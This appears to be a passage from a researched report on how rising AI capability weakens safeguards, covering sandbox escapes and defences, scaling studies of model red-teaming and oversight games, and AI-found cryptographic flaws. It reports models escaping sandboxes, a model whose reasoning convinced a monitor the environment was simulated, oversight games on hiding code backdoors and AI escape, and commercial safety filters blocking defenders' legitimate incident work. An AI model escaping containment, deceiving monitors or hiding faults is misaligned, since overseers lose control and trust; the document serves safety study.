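A model that can find a way out of a sandbox can also help its owner find flaws to fix. OpenAI reported the flaws its models had found to the maker of the affected service. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, cites the maker's release notes, which credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has its unreleased models try to break out of its sandboxes so that engineers can fix the weaknesses.

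However, repair can lag behind discovery. A maintainer has to confirm each report, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Better discovery doesn't by itself speed up any of these steps, though models can help with some of them.

Suppose the software around a sandbox has ten serious flaws, and a new model can find six. If the owner uses the model first and repairs all six, an attacker with the same model will find nothing, provided the model always finds the same six. If the owner has time to repair only two, the attacker can still find four. A later model that can find eight of the original ten would find two even after all six repairs. The owner therefore has to search again with each new model and finish the repairs before an attacker gets a comparable one.

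AI developers face this problem when they test their most capable model, because no equally capable model has been available to inspect the sandbox beforehand. Anthropic now asks its partners to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, offline and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it must stop and report it. This precaution is sensible, but it relies on the model to report what it finds, and a model that had learned to pursue a task by any means might not do so reliably.

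Defenders can also use models to detect an attack in progress. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. But The Record reports that when the team asked leading commercial models for help, the models' safety filters blocked the attack commands. The team had to use an open model on its own computers. The filters hindered only the defender in this case, because OpenAI's agents had run with reduced safeguards.

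### Barriers that don't depend on perfect software

A computer with no network connection is the clearest example of a barrier that doesn't weaken as models get better at coding. If the computer has no network cable or radio, a model can take control of every program on it and still not send a message to Hugging Face, because software can't add the missing hardware. The barrier can still fail if someone connects the computer to a network, carries an infected file to another computer, or acts on something the model has written.

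It is hard to disconnect a sandbox completely because the model usually runs outside it. Anthropic's standard for dangerous tests allows one outside connection, to the service that runs the model, and the software at both ends has to be secure. To remove the connection, a developer would have to run the model on the isolated hardware too, which for a leading model means setting aside a large and expensive group of machines.

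Keeping secrets out of the sandbox also helps, because a model can't steal a password that isn't there, however well it programs. Anthropic tells its partners to keep even the keys to Anthropic's own service outside the test environment. The model could still get a secret stored elsewhere if it could reach that place, trick someone into revealing the secret, or break the cryptography protecting it.

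When a task needs a network, engineers can block all outgoing traffic by default and permit only what the task requires, as Anthropic now does on its computing clusters. This still depends on software, but it makes omissions easier to notice. If someone forgets a rule, the task usually fails and someone complains, whereas a forgotten rule on a network that allows traffic by default leaves an opening that nobody notices.

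Direct checks reduce configuration errors further. Anthropic now expects testers to confirm before every test that the sandbox is sealed. If such checks caught nine errors in ten, the sandbox with 20 settings would have a 2% chance of a remaining error instead of 18%. The checks would have caught the open connection at Irregular, provided both companies agreed it should be closed, but probably not OpenAI's problem, because that connection appeared closed until a model found the flaw.

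Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. Two layers that each had an independent 18% chance of an error would both fail only about 3% of the time. But layers that share a supplier, template or piece of software can fail for the same reason, and then the second adds much less protection. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may not be independent of the model either. When Anthropic tried such a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor raised no alarm because the model's reasoning had convinced it that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the same behaviour.

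The most secure setups also limit what a test can measure. The UK AI Security Institute had a good reason to allow internet access, since real attackers use it and a model without it may look less dangerous than it is. A developer can still block access for its riskiest tests and accept the loss of realism. Blocking access is harder in everyday use, because an agent that books travel or repairs a live website has to be online.

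## Two attempts to predict failure from a gap in capability

Most of the experiments on CAPTCHAs, watermarks, reviewers and sandboxes compared only a few models, or changed the method along with the model. Two studies from 2025 each ran a single contest with many models of different ability. In one, models tried to talk other models out of their refusals, and in the other they tried to outwit an overseer, another model assigned to catch them. Both studies relate the outcome to the capability gap, the difference in measured general ability between the attacker and the model it faces. If that relationship were reliable, developers could estimate how well a safeguard would work against a model not yet built.

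### Talking a model out of a refusal

Before a company releases a model, testers called red-teamers try to get it to comply with requests it should refuse. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) used models as the attackers, in automated attacks that mimic human red-teamers. They tested more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They measured each model's general ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

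More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with high scores on MMLU-Pro's social-science questions also tended to succeed more often. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that companies should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But the social-science result is weak evidence that persuasion is a separate skill, because a model that does well in one subject usually does well in the others.

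### A curve for each target

The study fits a separate S-shaped curve to each target:

log-odds of success = k × gap + b

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The gap is the attacker's score minus the target's, both also converted to log-odds. The slope k measures how much a more capable attacker gains, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues report a median k of 1.73 and a median b of −0.79.

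With these medians, an attacker succeeds about 31% of the time against an equally capable target. The table shows the same curve's predictions for a fixed target that answers 60% of the benchmark questions correctly.

| Attacker's benchmark score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|
| 40% | 10% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 91% |

A fixed target therefore becomes less safe as attackers improve. This matters most for downloaded models, because their developers can't update them. But the UK AI Security Institute notes that anyone with such a model can cheaply remove its refusals, so an attacker has little need to persuade it to comply. A company that runs a model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguard at any time, so the target need not stay fixed.

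The curve fit some open models well, scoring about 0.8 where 1 would be perfect, but it fit OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro poorly. These were leading models in early 2025, so the fit was worst for the kind of target that would matter most to a forecaster. One possible reason is that when nearly every attack on a model fails, there is little variation for a curve to explain. Some early Llama models from Meta were also outliers.

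*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, an earlier version of the paper, covered more than 500 pairs. The later title replaces "laws" with "trends", which describes the evidence better.

### How to score an oversight game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied weaker models that oversee stronger ones. They treated oversight as a game that either the overseer or the attacker wins, and scored the players with Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If Δ is the overseer's score minus the attacker's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

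P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Players with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 200 points gives the overseer a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. Setting ten-to-one odds at 400 points is a convention from chess. The chances depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's score would not change them.

The researchers had 14 models play against one another as both overseer and attacker, though one or two models missed some games. For each game, they gave every model one Elo score as overseer and another as attacker, chosen to match the observed win rates as closely as possible. They measured general ability with a third Elo score, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

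### Two plateaus and a slope

Engels and colleagues expect a model's skill at a particular game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play, rise as its general ability improves, and level off once it has nothing left to learn about the game. For example, a toddler who learns a few more words still can't play chess, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, however capable they are at other things.

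They checked this with a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21, because the opponent can't get from one of these numbers to the next in one move. Models wrote programs to play the game. As expected, the weakest models' programs scored badly, stronger models' programs scored better, and the scores levelled off once the models had found the winning strategy.

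Between the plateaus, the researchers assume that a model's score at the game rises in a straight line with its general ability. The slope can differ between the overseer and the attacker. Suppose the two start level on both measures and each gains 500 points of general ability. If the overseer's game score rises by 0.6 per point and the attacker's by 1.0, they gain 300 and 500 points at the game. The attacker then leads by 200, and the overseer wins about 24% of the time. If the slopes are swapped, the overseer wins about 76% of the time. The two sides remain equal in general ability in both cases, so the change would not be visible from the capability gap alone.

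### Four games with different slopes

In Mafia, five villagers act as overseers and try to identify one secret enemy among them through discussion and votes. Both sides' scores rose with the models' general ability, but the villagers' scores rose faster, so more capable models improved more at detecting deception than at deceiving.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who can't see the source material picks the winner. More capable judges did better, but the debaters' score stayed roughly constant as they became more capable. A more capable debater argues better for both the true answer and the false one, so the gains largely cancel out. The pattern was similar on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth the judges hardly improved either.

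The least encouraging game was Backdoor Code, in which the attacker hides a fault in a working program and the overseer has to notice it. Here the attackers' score rose much faster, but it started low, and even the strongest attackers did not clearly beat the weakest overseers more than half the time.

More capable attackers also produced working faults more often, but they were no better at hiding them. Suppose a working fault always has a 50% chance of getting past the overseer. An attacker who produces one in 20% of attempts wins 10% of games, and an attacker who produces one in 80% wins 40%. Even an attacker who always produces one wins only 50%. The steep slope may therefore flatten, much as short political messages stopped becoming more persuasive once models could reliably stay on topic. It would stay steep if future models also got better at concealment.

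Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI that is trying to escape, another plays its monitor, and a narrator model decides what happens over five simulated months. The monitors' score rose with general ability, while the attackers' score was mostly flat.

### Chains of overseers

A person may be unable to oversee a very capable model directly. Nested oversight divides the gap in capability into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted to oversee a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

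Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's score. The target is 600 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance of success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 300 | 64% | 41% |
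| 3 | 200 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 150 | 81% | 43% |

Three steps are best here. Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. If the game gave the overseer no advantage at equal ability, a single step would succeed 3.1% of the time and two steps only 2.3%. Nested oversight can therefore help only when the game favours the overseer.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well nested oversight would work in their four games if the target were 400 points more capable than the first overseer. The estimates assume the best number of steps for each game.

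| Game | Score that rises faster with general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Attacker's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer's | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is hardly better than no oversight, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Wargames has the lowest figure even though its slopes favour the overseer. Slopes measure how quickly each side improves, and an overseer can improve faster than the attacker and still be far behind.

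The estimates also treat the steps as independent, but all the overseers might share a blind spot, or one undetected failure might put an untrustworthy model in charge of the next step. Dependence can also help. If one shared strength decided all three steps in the invented example, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 44%. The chain also needs a trustworthy model at each step, and winning a game against a model doesn't by itself make that model trustworthy.

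### Beyond the fitted range

The general scores in the oversight study span 274 points, from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for a version of GPT-4o, so no overseer faced an attacker 400 points more capable. The success rates in the table are extrapolated from the fitted lines, and those for larger gaps lie even further beyond the data.

They also assume that neither side reaches a plateau, although plateaus are a central part of the theory. In the example with slopes of 1.0 for the overseer and 0.6 for the attacker, the overseer had a 76% chance of winning. If the overseer instead stops improving at the game after the first 250 points of general ability, its score rises by 250 instead of 500, the attacker's still rises by 300, and the overseer wins only 43% of the time. A forecaster could not have predicted this from data collected before the plateau. If the attacker reached a plateau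 instead, the forecast would underestimate the overseer's chance of winning.

The refusal curve has a similar problem at the top of its scale, because converting scores to log-odds stretches small differences between very high scores. On the median curve, an attacker who improves from 60% to 61% on the benchmark raises the odds of success by about 8%, while improving from 98% to 99% more than triples them. Near the top, a few ambiguous questions or errors in the benchmark's answer key could therefore change the forecast a great deal. Lewis's objection that AI tests rank models without measuring the distance between them is particularly serious here.

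Panfilov and colleagues left some closed models out of their fit, which is a useful check on whether the curve holds for other companies' models. Predicting a later generation is harder because those models may be trained differently. The oversight experiments ran from February to April 2025, and leading models have since become far more capable than any of the 14 models used.

### Games and benchmarks as stand-ins

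The models in the oversight games behaved deceptively because the researchers told them to. A model that had learned to deceive during training might behave quite differently, but the researchers could not retrain the many models that companies keep closed. They also acknowledge that the hidden faults in the games were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people. They add that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

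Wargames depends heavily on its narrator, which always ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma appeared in 12% of the transcripts as the person the AI tries to manipulate. The models also used similar strategies regardless of general ability, which may explain why stronger attackers did not win more often. That result may therefore reflect patterns in how the narrator and the models write escape stories more than any limit on what an escaping model could do.

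Applying results from one game to another is risky too. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the usual experiments on debate don't generalise to other methods of oversight, and the differences among the four slopes support this. The success rates are also for oversight protocols that no leading AI company has been documented using in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

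Human votes in Chatbot Arena are another imperfect measure of capability. People may prefer an answer because it is friendly or well laid out, and Engels and colleagues suggest that such preferences explain why some weaker models did not fit the expected curve in the counting game. MMLU-Pro questions have right answers, but they test academic knowledge rather than the ability to hold a conversation and adapt to replies, which an attacker needs.

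### Later experiments

Nathanson, Williams and Matuszek came closest to replicating the refusal study in *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025). They ran more than 6,000 conversations between attacking and target models with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, and three other models rated the harm in the replies. Harm rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's. The correlation was 0.51, so relative size accounts for about a quarter of the variation in harm.

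An attacker's willingness to take part mattered more. Attackers that often refused caused much less harm, with a correlation of −0.93 between refusal and harm. Harm also varied more across attackers than across targets. The experiment supports the direction of the relationship, but it suggests that a forecast based on relative size would often be wrong about individual models.

A more capable model isn't always a better attacker, either. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks on faithfulness, roughly whether a model's answers stick to the information it has been given. The most successful attacker was Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest in the test. It succeeded 13.0% of the time against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, while another copy of that Llama model succeeded 2.9% of the time. Faithfulness is a different safeguard from refusal, so this result doesn't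 contradict the refusal curve, but it shows that the curve may not apply to other safeguards.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) raises a similar doubt about overseers. It found no link between nine models' general ability and how far they fell short as safety monitors, although a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

Research on how size affects a target's resistance gives mixed results as well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier work in which larger models were harder to red-team if they had been through RLHF, but not otherwise. In other work on the same list, size made no difference within a family of models, or made models more vulnerable to one kind of attack. Researchers can't simply pool these results to get a better curve, because studies use different methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of multi-turn attacks, for example, differ in their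 harmful requests, length limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules.

### From a gap to a date

Even a perfect curve for predicting failure from the capability gap would not show whether a safeguard weakens over time, because the gap depends on both the attacker and the target. If both score 60% on the benchmark today and the median refusal curve holds for every future model, the change in the gap would still depend on how much each side's score changes.

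| What happens next | Attacker's score | Target's score | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 60% | 60% | 31% |
| Only the attacker improves | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| Only the target improves | 60% | 80% | 8% |
| Both improve equally | 80% | 80% | 31% |

The same curve predicts that the safeguard will get much weaker, get much stronger or stay as it is, depending on who the attackers will be and which models they will be able to use.

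Panfilov and colleagues expect the third row for human red-teamers. If people's ability stays the same while models improve, people may eventually be unable to talk the best models out of refusing. That would help a company worried about human attackers, but its own testers would also stop finding weaknesses that a capable model could still exploit. The forecast is less convincing for people who use models as tools, since their ability rises as the models improve.

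So far, there is little sign of this effect in attacks designed by people. The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public competition to compare models' scores on a science benchmark with how well they resisted attack. Differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it understands conversations that the weaker model monitoring it does not.

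In the refusal curve, much of that effort would appear as a change in b. If a developer's safety training reduced b from −0.79 to −2.79, an equally capable attacker's success rate would fall from 31% to 6%, with no change in the capability gap. Forecasting next year's attacks therefore requires predicting the developer's budget and priorities as well as both models' ability.

Attackers can also use more computing power. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often when they used more computing power, and that attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from training models to resist attacks. But it also found that larger models with such training might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Extrapolating from the current balance could therefore be wrong about which side will have the advantage.

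The total risk of failure also grows over time, even if nothing about the contest changes. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which each new round of oversight has the same chance of failing and a single failure means losing control permanently. With a 10% chance of failure in each round, the chance of getting through seven rounds safely is 48%. If a company went through one round a year, failure would become more likely than not after seven years. With a round every four months, it would take two years and four months.

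## Digital signatures and mathematical skill

A model that rewrites content can damage its watermark. A signed provenance record is a note of origin attached to a file, separate from the content. Skill at writing, drawing or persuading doesn't help anyone fake the record's digital signature, but skill at mathematics might, because signatures depend on mathematical problems with no known fast solution.

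### How a record is made and checked

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of a camera that signs its photographs:

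1. The camera uses a hash function to turn the photograph into a short number, which changes completely if even one pixel changes.
2. The camera writes a set of statements that includes this number, details of the camera and a small preview of the picture.
3. It lists the statements in a document called a claim and signs the claim with its private key.
4. It stores the statements, the claim and the signature inside the image file.

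The file also needs a certificate, in which a recognised authority vouches for the key's holder. Websites and signed PDFs use the same kind of certificate (C2PA, 2025).

To check the photograph, software uses the public key to test the signature. It confirms that the certificate traces back to an authority on C2PA's trust list and was valid at the time of signing. Finally, it recalculates the photograph's hash and compares it with the one in the record. If someone has changed the picture without adding a new record, the hashes won't match.

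An editing program that supports the C2PA standard adds its own record and keeps the earlier ones. Under the newer version 2.3, the program can remove some earlier statements, perhaps to protect a photographer's identity, but it must record the removal. It can't reword a signed statement or remove the list of edits.

### Forging a record and losing one

To forge a record, an attacker needs a signature from a trusted key. C2PA says forgery would require breaking current cryptographic standards, which it calls infeasible with today's technology. An attacker could instead steal a private key. Keys are stored on servers and devices that run software, so stealing one depends partly on coding skill, as escaping a sandbox does. If the owner notices the theft, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate, and trusted time-stamps can distinguish records signed before the theft from later ones.

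A valid record shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the statements are true. The standard is designed to leave that judgment to people. A news agency could sign a genuine photograph that carries the wrong date. Anthropic also warns that a report written by a person could carry a Claude credential because the person used Claude to convert the file.

Losing a record takes no skill. A screenshot copies the picture but not the record, and saving the file again or converting it to another format can also remove the record. C2PA allows companies to keep copies of records in a database, where software can look them up using a watermark or the image's general appearance. If an attacker removes the watermark, this lookup may fail, but the attacker still can't sign a false record.

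Suppose 1,000 images are circulating online. An AI company that signs all its images made 200 of them, and the other 800 are photographs from cameras that don't sign their pictures. If sharing strips the signed records from 90% of the company's images, 20 still have one, and their origin is clear. Of the 980 images without a record, 180, or about 18%, are AI-generated, compared with 20% of all the images, so a viewer learns almost nothing from a missing record. A missing record would be more informative if nearly all cameras signed their pictures and nearly all websites preserved the records.

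### Why mathematical skill matters

A private key is mathematically related to its public key, whereas a randomly chosen password has no pattern to reason about. In RSA, a widely used scheme, the relationship involves multiplying two prime numbers. Multiplying 1,009 by 2,003 to get 2,021,027 is easy, but finding the two primes from 2,021,027 is harder. Nobody has published a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long.

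Digital signatures rely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice. The designers of CAPTCHAs also relied on such an assumption. The main evidence for the assumptions behind today's signatures is that experts have tried for years to solve the problems and failed. This is good evidence about what human experts can do, but weaker evidence about models that may be better at mathematics.

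C2PA records typically use RSA or elliptic-curve schemes, according to Certivu, which sells its own system for signing content. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing "post-quantum" standards since 2024. These are based on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for one of these standards and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

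In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that the model Claude Mythos Preview had effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this branch of mathematics, gave the model occasional guidance, mostly on managing the project.

Key strength is the exponent in the number of operations an attacker needs, so halving the key strength reduces the work by far more than half. The table assumes a million machines that each perform a billion operations a second.

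| Operations needed | Time |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ | about 10 million billion years |
| 2¹²⁷ (half the work) | about 5 million billion years |
| 2⁶⁴ (half the key strength) | about 5 hours |

For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work of an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would have restored the original strength but removed many of HAWK's advantages over its rivals. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026). No product used HAWK, so none needed to replace it.

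HAWK's estimated strength stayed much the same through two years of review, even as models improved, and then dropped within days because of one new idea. A forecaster who had plotted it before the drop would have seen no downward trend.

Researchers can still measure the skill itself. Anthropic and three universities built CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing successive models. Anthropic says that in one year models went from failing against the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. But researchers can't tell from success against easier ciphers when a full-strength one will fail. In the same project, Mythos Preview sped up the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. That version uses 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling, and the full version was unaffected.

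### The December 2026 statement

HAWK was only a candidate, but AI companies have since disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems already in use. The NSA, which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, and two other US government offices announced this on 2 December and said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a programming error won't remove them. The companies say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of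 several years from now.

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether C2PA signatures are affected. According to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the discovery and advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include most provenance records. However, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026). A weakness can also make forging a signature easier without making it practical, as with the larger versions of HAWK.

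If a signature scheme failed completely, attackers could forge its signatures, making them "effectively meaningless", as transparency.dev puts it. A valid record would then no longer be good evidence of where it came from.

### Why one scheme can fail while others stand

Signature schemes rely on different mathematical problems, so solving one problem doesn't necessarily solve the others. HAWK and the new signature standard ML-DSA both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, but they rely on different problems about them. Anthropic says the HAWK finding is specific to HAWK.

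Related schemes can still share a weakness. On 30 November, Anthropic published separate results on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes cryptography faster but gives an attacker more structure to exploit. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that ML-DSA uses structured lattices, as do the encryption standard ML-KEM and another signature scheme, FN-DSA.

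The new method needs a quantum computer and would help only at sizes far beyond those in use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the method to improve but doesn't know whether improvements will ever matter in practice. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

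CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. If a record needed both an ML-DSA signature and one from SLH-DSA, a standard based on hash functions, a breakthrough on lattices alone wouldn't be enough to forge it. Using two signatures makes the record larger and slower to check.

### How a scheme is replaced

To replace a signature scheme, signing software has to adopt the new one, authorities have to issue new certificates, and checking software has to recognise the new signatures and eventually reject the old ones. The PDF industry has started this process. According to the PDF Association, two companies, BFO and Adobe, exchanged the first PDF signed with ML-DSA in May 2025, and the industry later agreed to add ML-DSA and SLH-DSA to the PDF standard.

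Organisations can prepare by listing where they use each scheme and designing systems so that they can swap one for another, which is called cryptographic agility. Swapping is difficult when the scheme is built into equipment for its whole working life. Sabin (2026) also describes this problem in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. A camera with a signing chip that can't be updated would have to keep using the old scheme or stop signing.

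An executive order in June moved the US government's deadline for the post-quantum transition from 2035 to 2030. Apple, Google and six other technology companies called for a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). But Ryan advises organisations that already use the new lattice standards not to rush into changing them again, because a mistake during the change is a bigger danger than the November results.

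Replacing a signature scheme is in one way easier than replacing an encryption scheme. Someone who stores encrypted messages today may be able to read them after a later breakthrough, even if the sender has since switched schemes. A provenance record has no secret content to expose, but if its signature scheme fails, people may no longer be able to tell an old record from a backdated forgery. Archives can reduce this risk by adding a time-stamp under a newer scheme while the old one is still sound, and C2PA's format allows people to add time-stamps later.

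### Testing before adoption

NIST publishes candidate schemes so that people can try to break them before anyone relies on them. Some candidates failed before models could help find weaknesses. In an earlier round, researchers found that they could completely break one, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop. It took $100,000 of computing to find a weakness in HAWK that might otherwise have surfaced after software makers had built the scheme into their products.

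The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that this is the best time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is just choosing its new schemes. He makes an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems at once, which would leave nothing safe to switch to.

Failed attacks are useful too, if researchers report them. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. CIRG urges AI companies to publish which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. If a company reports only its successes, others cannot tell a strong scheme from one it never tested.

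People still have to check what models find, which can be slow. Anthropic could confirm that the HAWK attack worked by running it from start to finish, but the AES result took the model about a week to find and two researchers nearly a month to verify. Early testing also can't help with schemes already in wide use, such as those in the December statement. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on these schemes, but attackers may eventually have other models with the same skill.

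### Signatures compared with watermarks

There is no proof that signatures or watermarks will stay secure. But the impossibility theorem for watermarks implies that, under its assumptions, no design can survive every rewrite, and no known design does. No comparable theorem rules out secure signatures. If mathematicians or models break one signature scheme, its users can switch to another based on a different mathematical problem, provided they do so in time.

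A screenshot of a file doesn't include the file's signed record, however strong the signature is, which helps explain why the European Code of Practice generally calls for a watermark as well.
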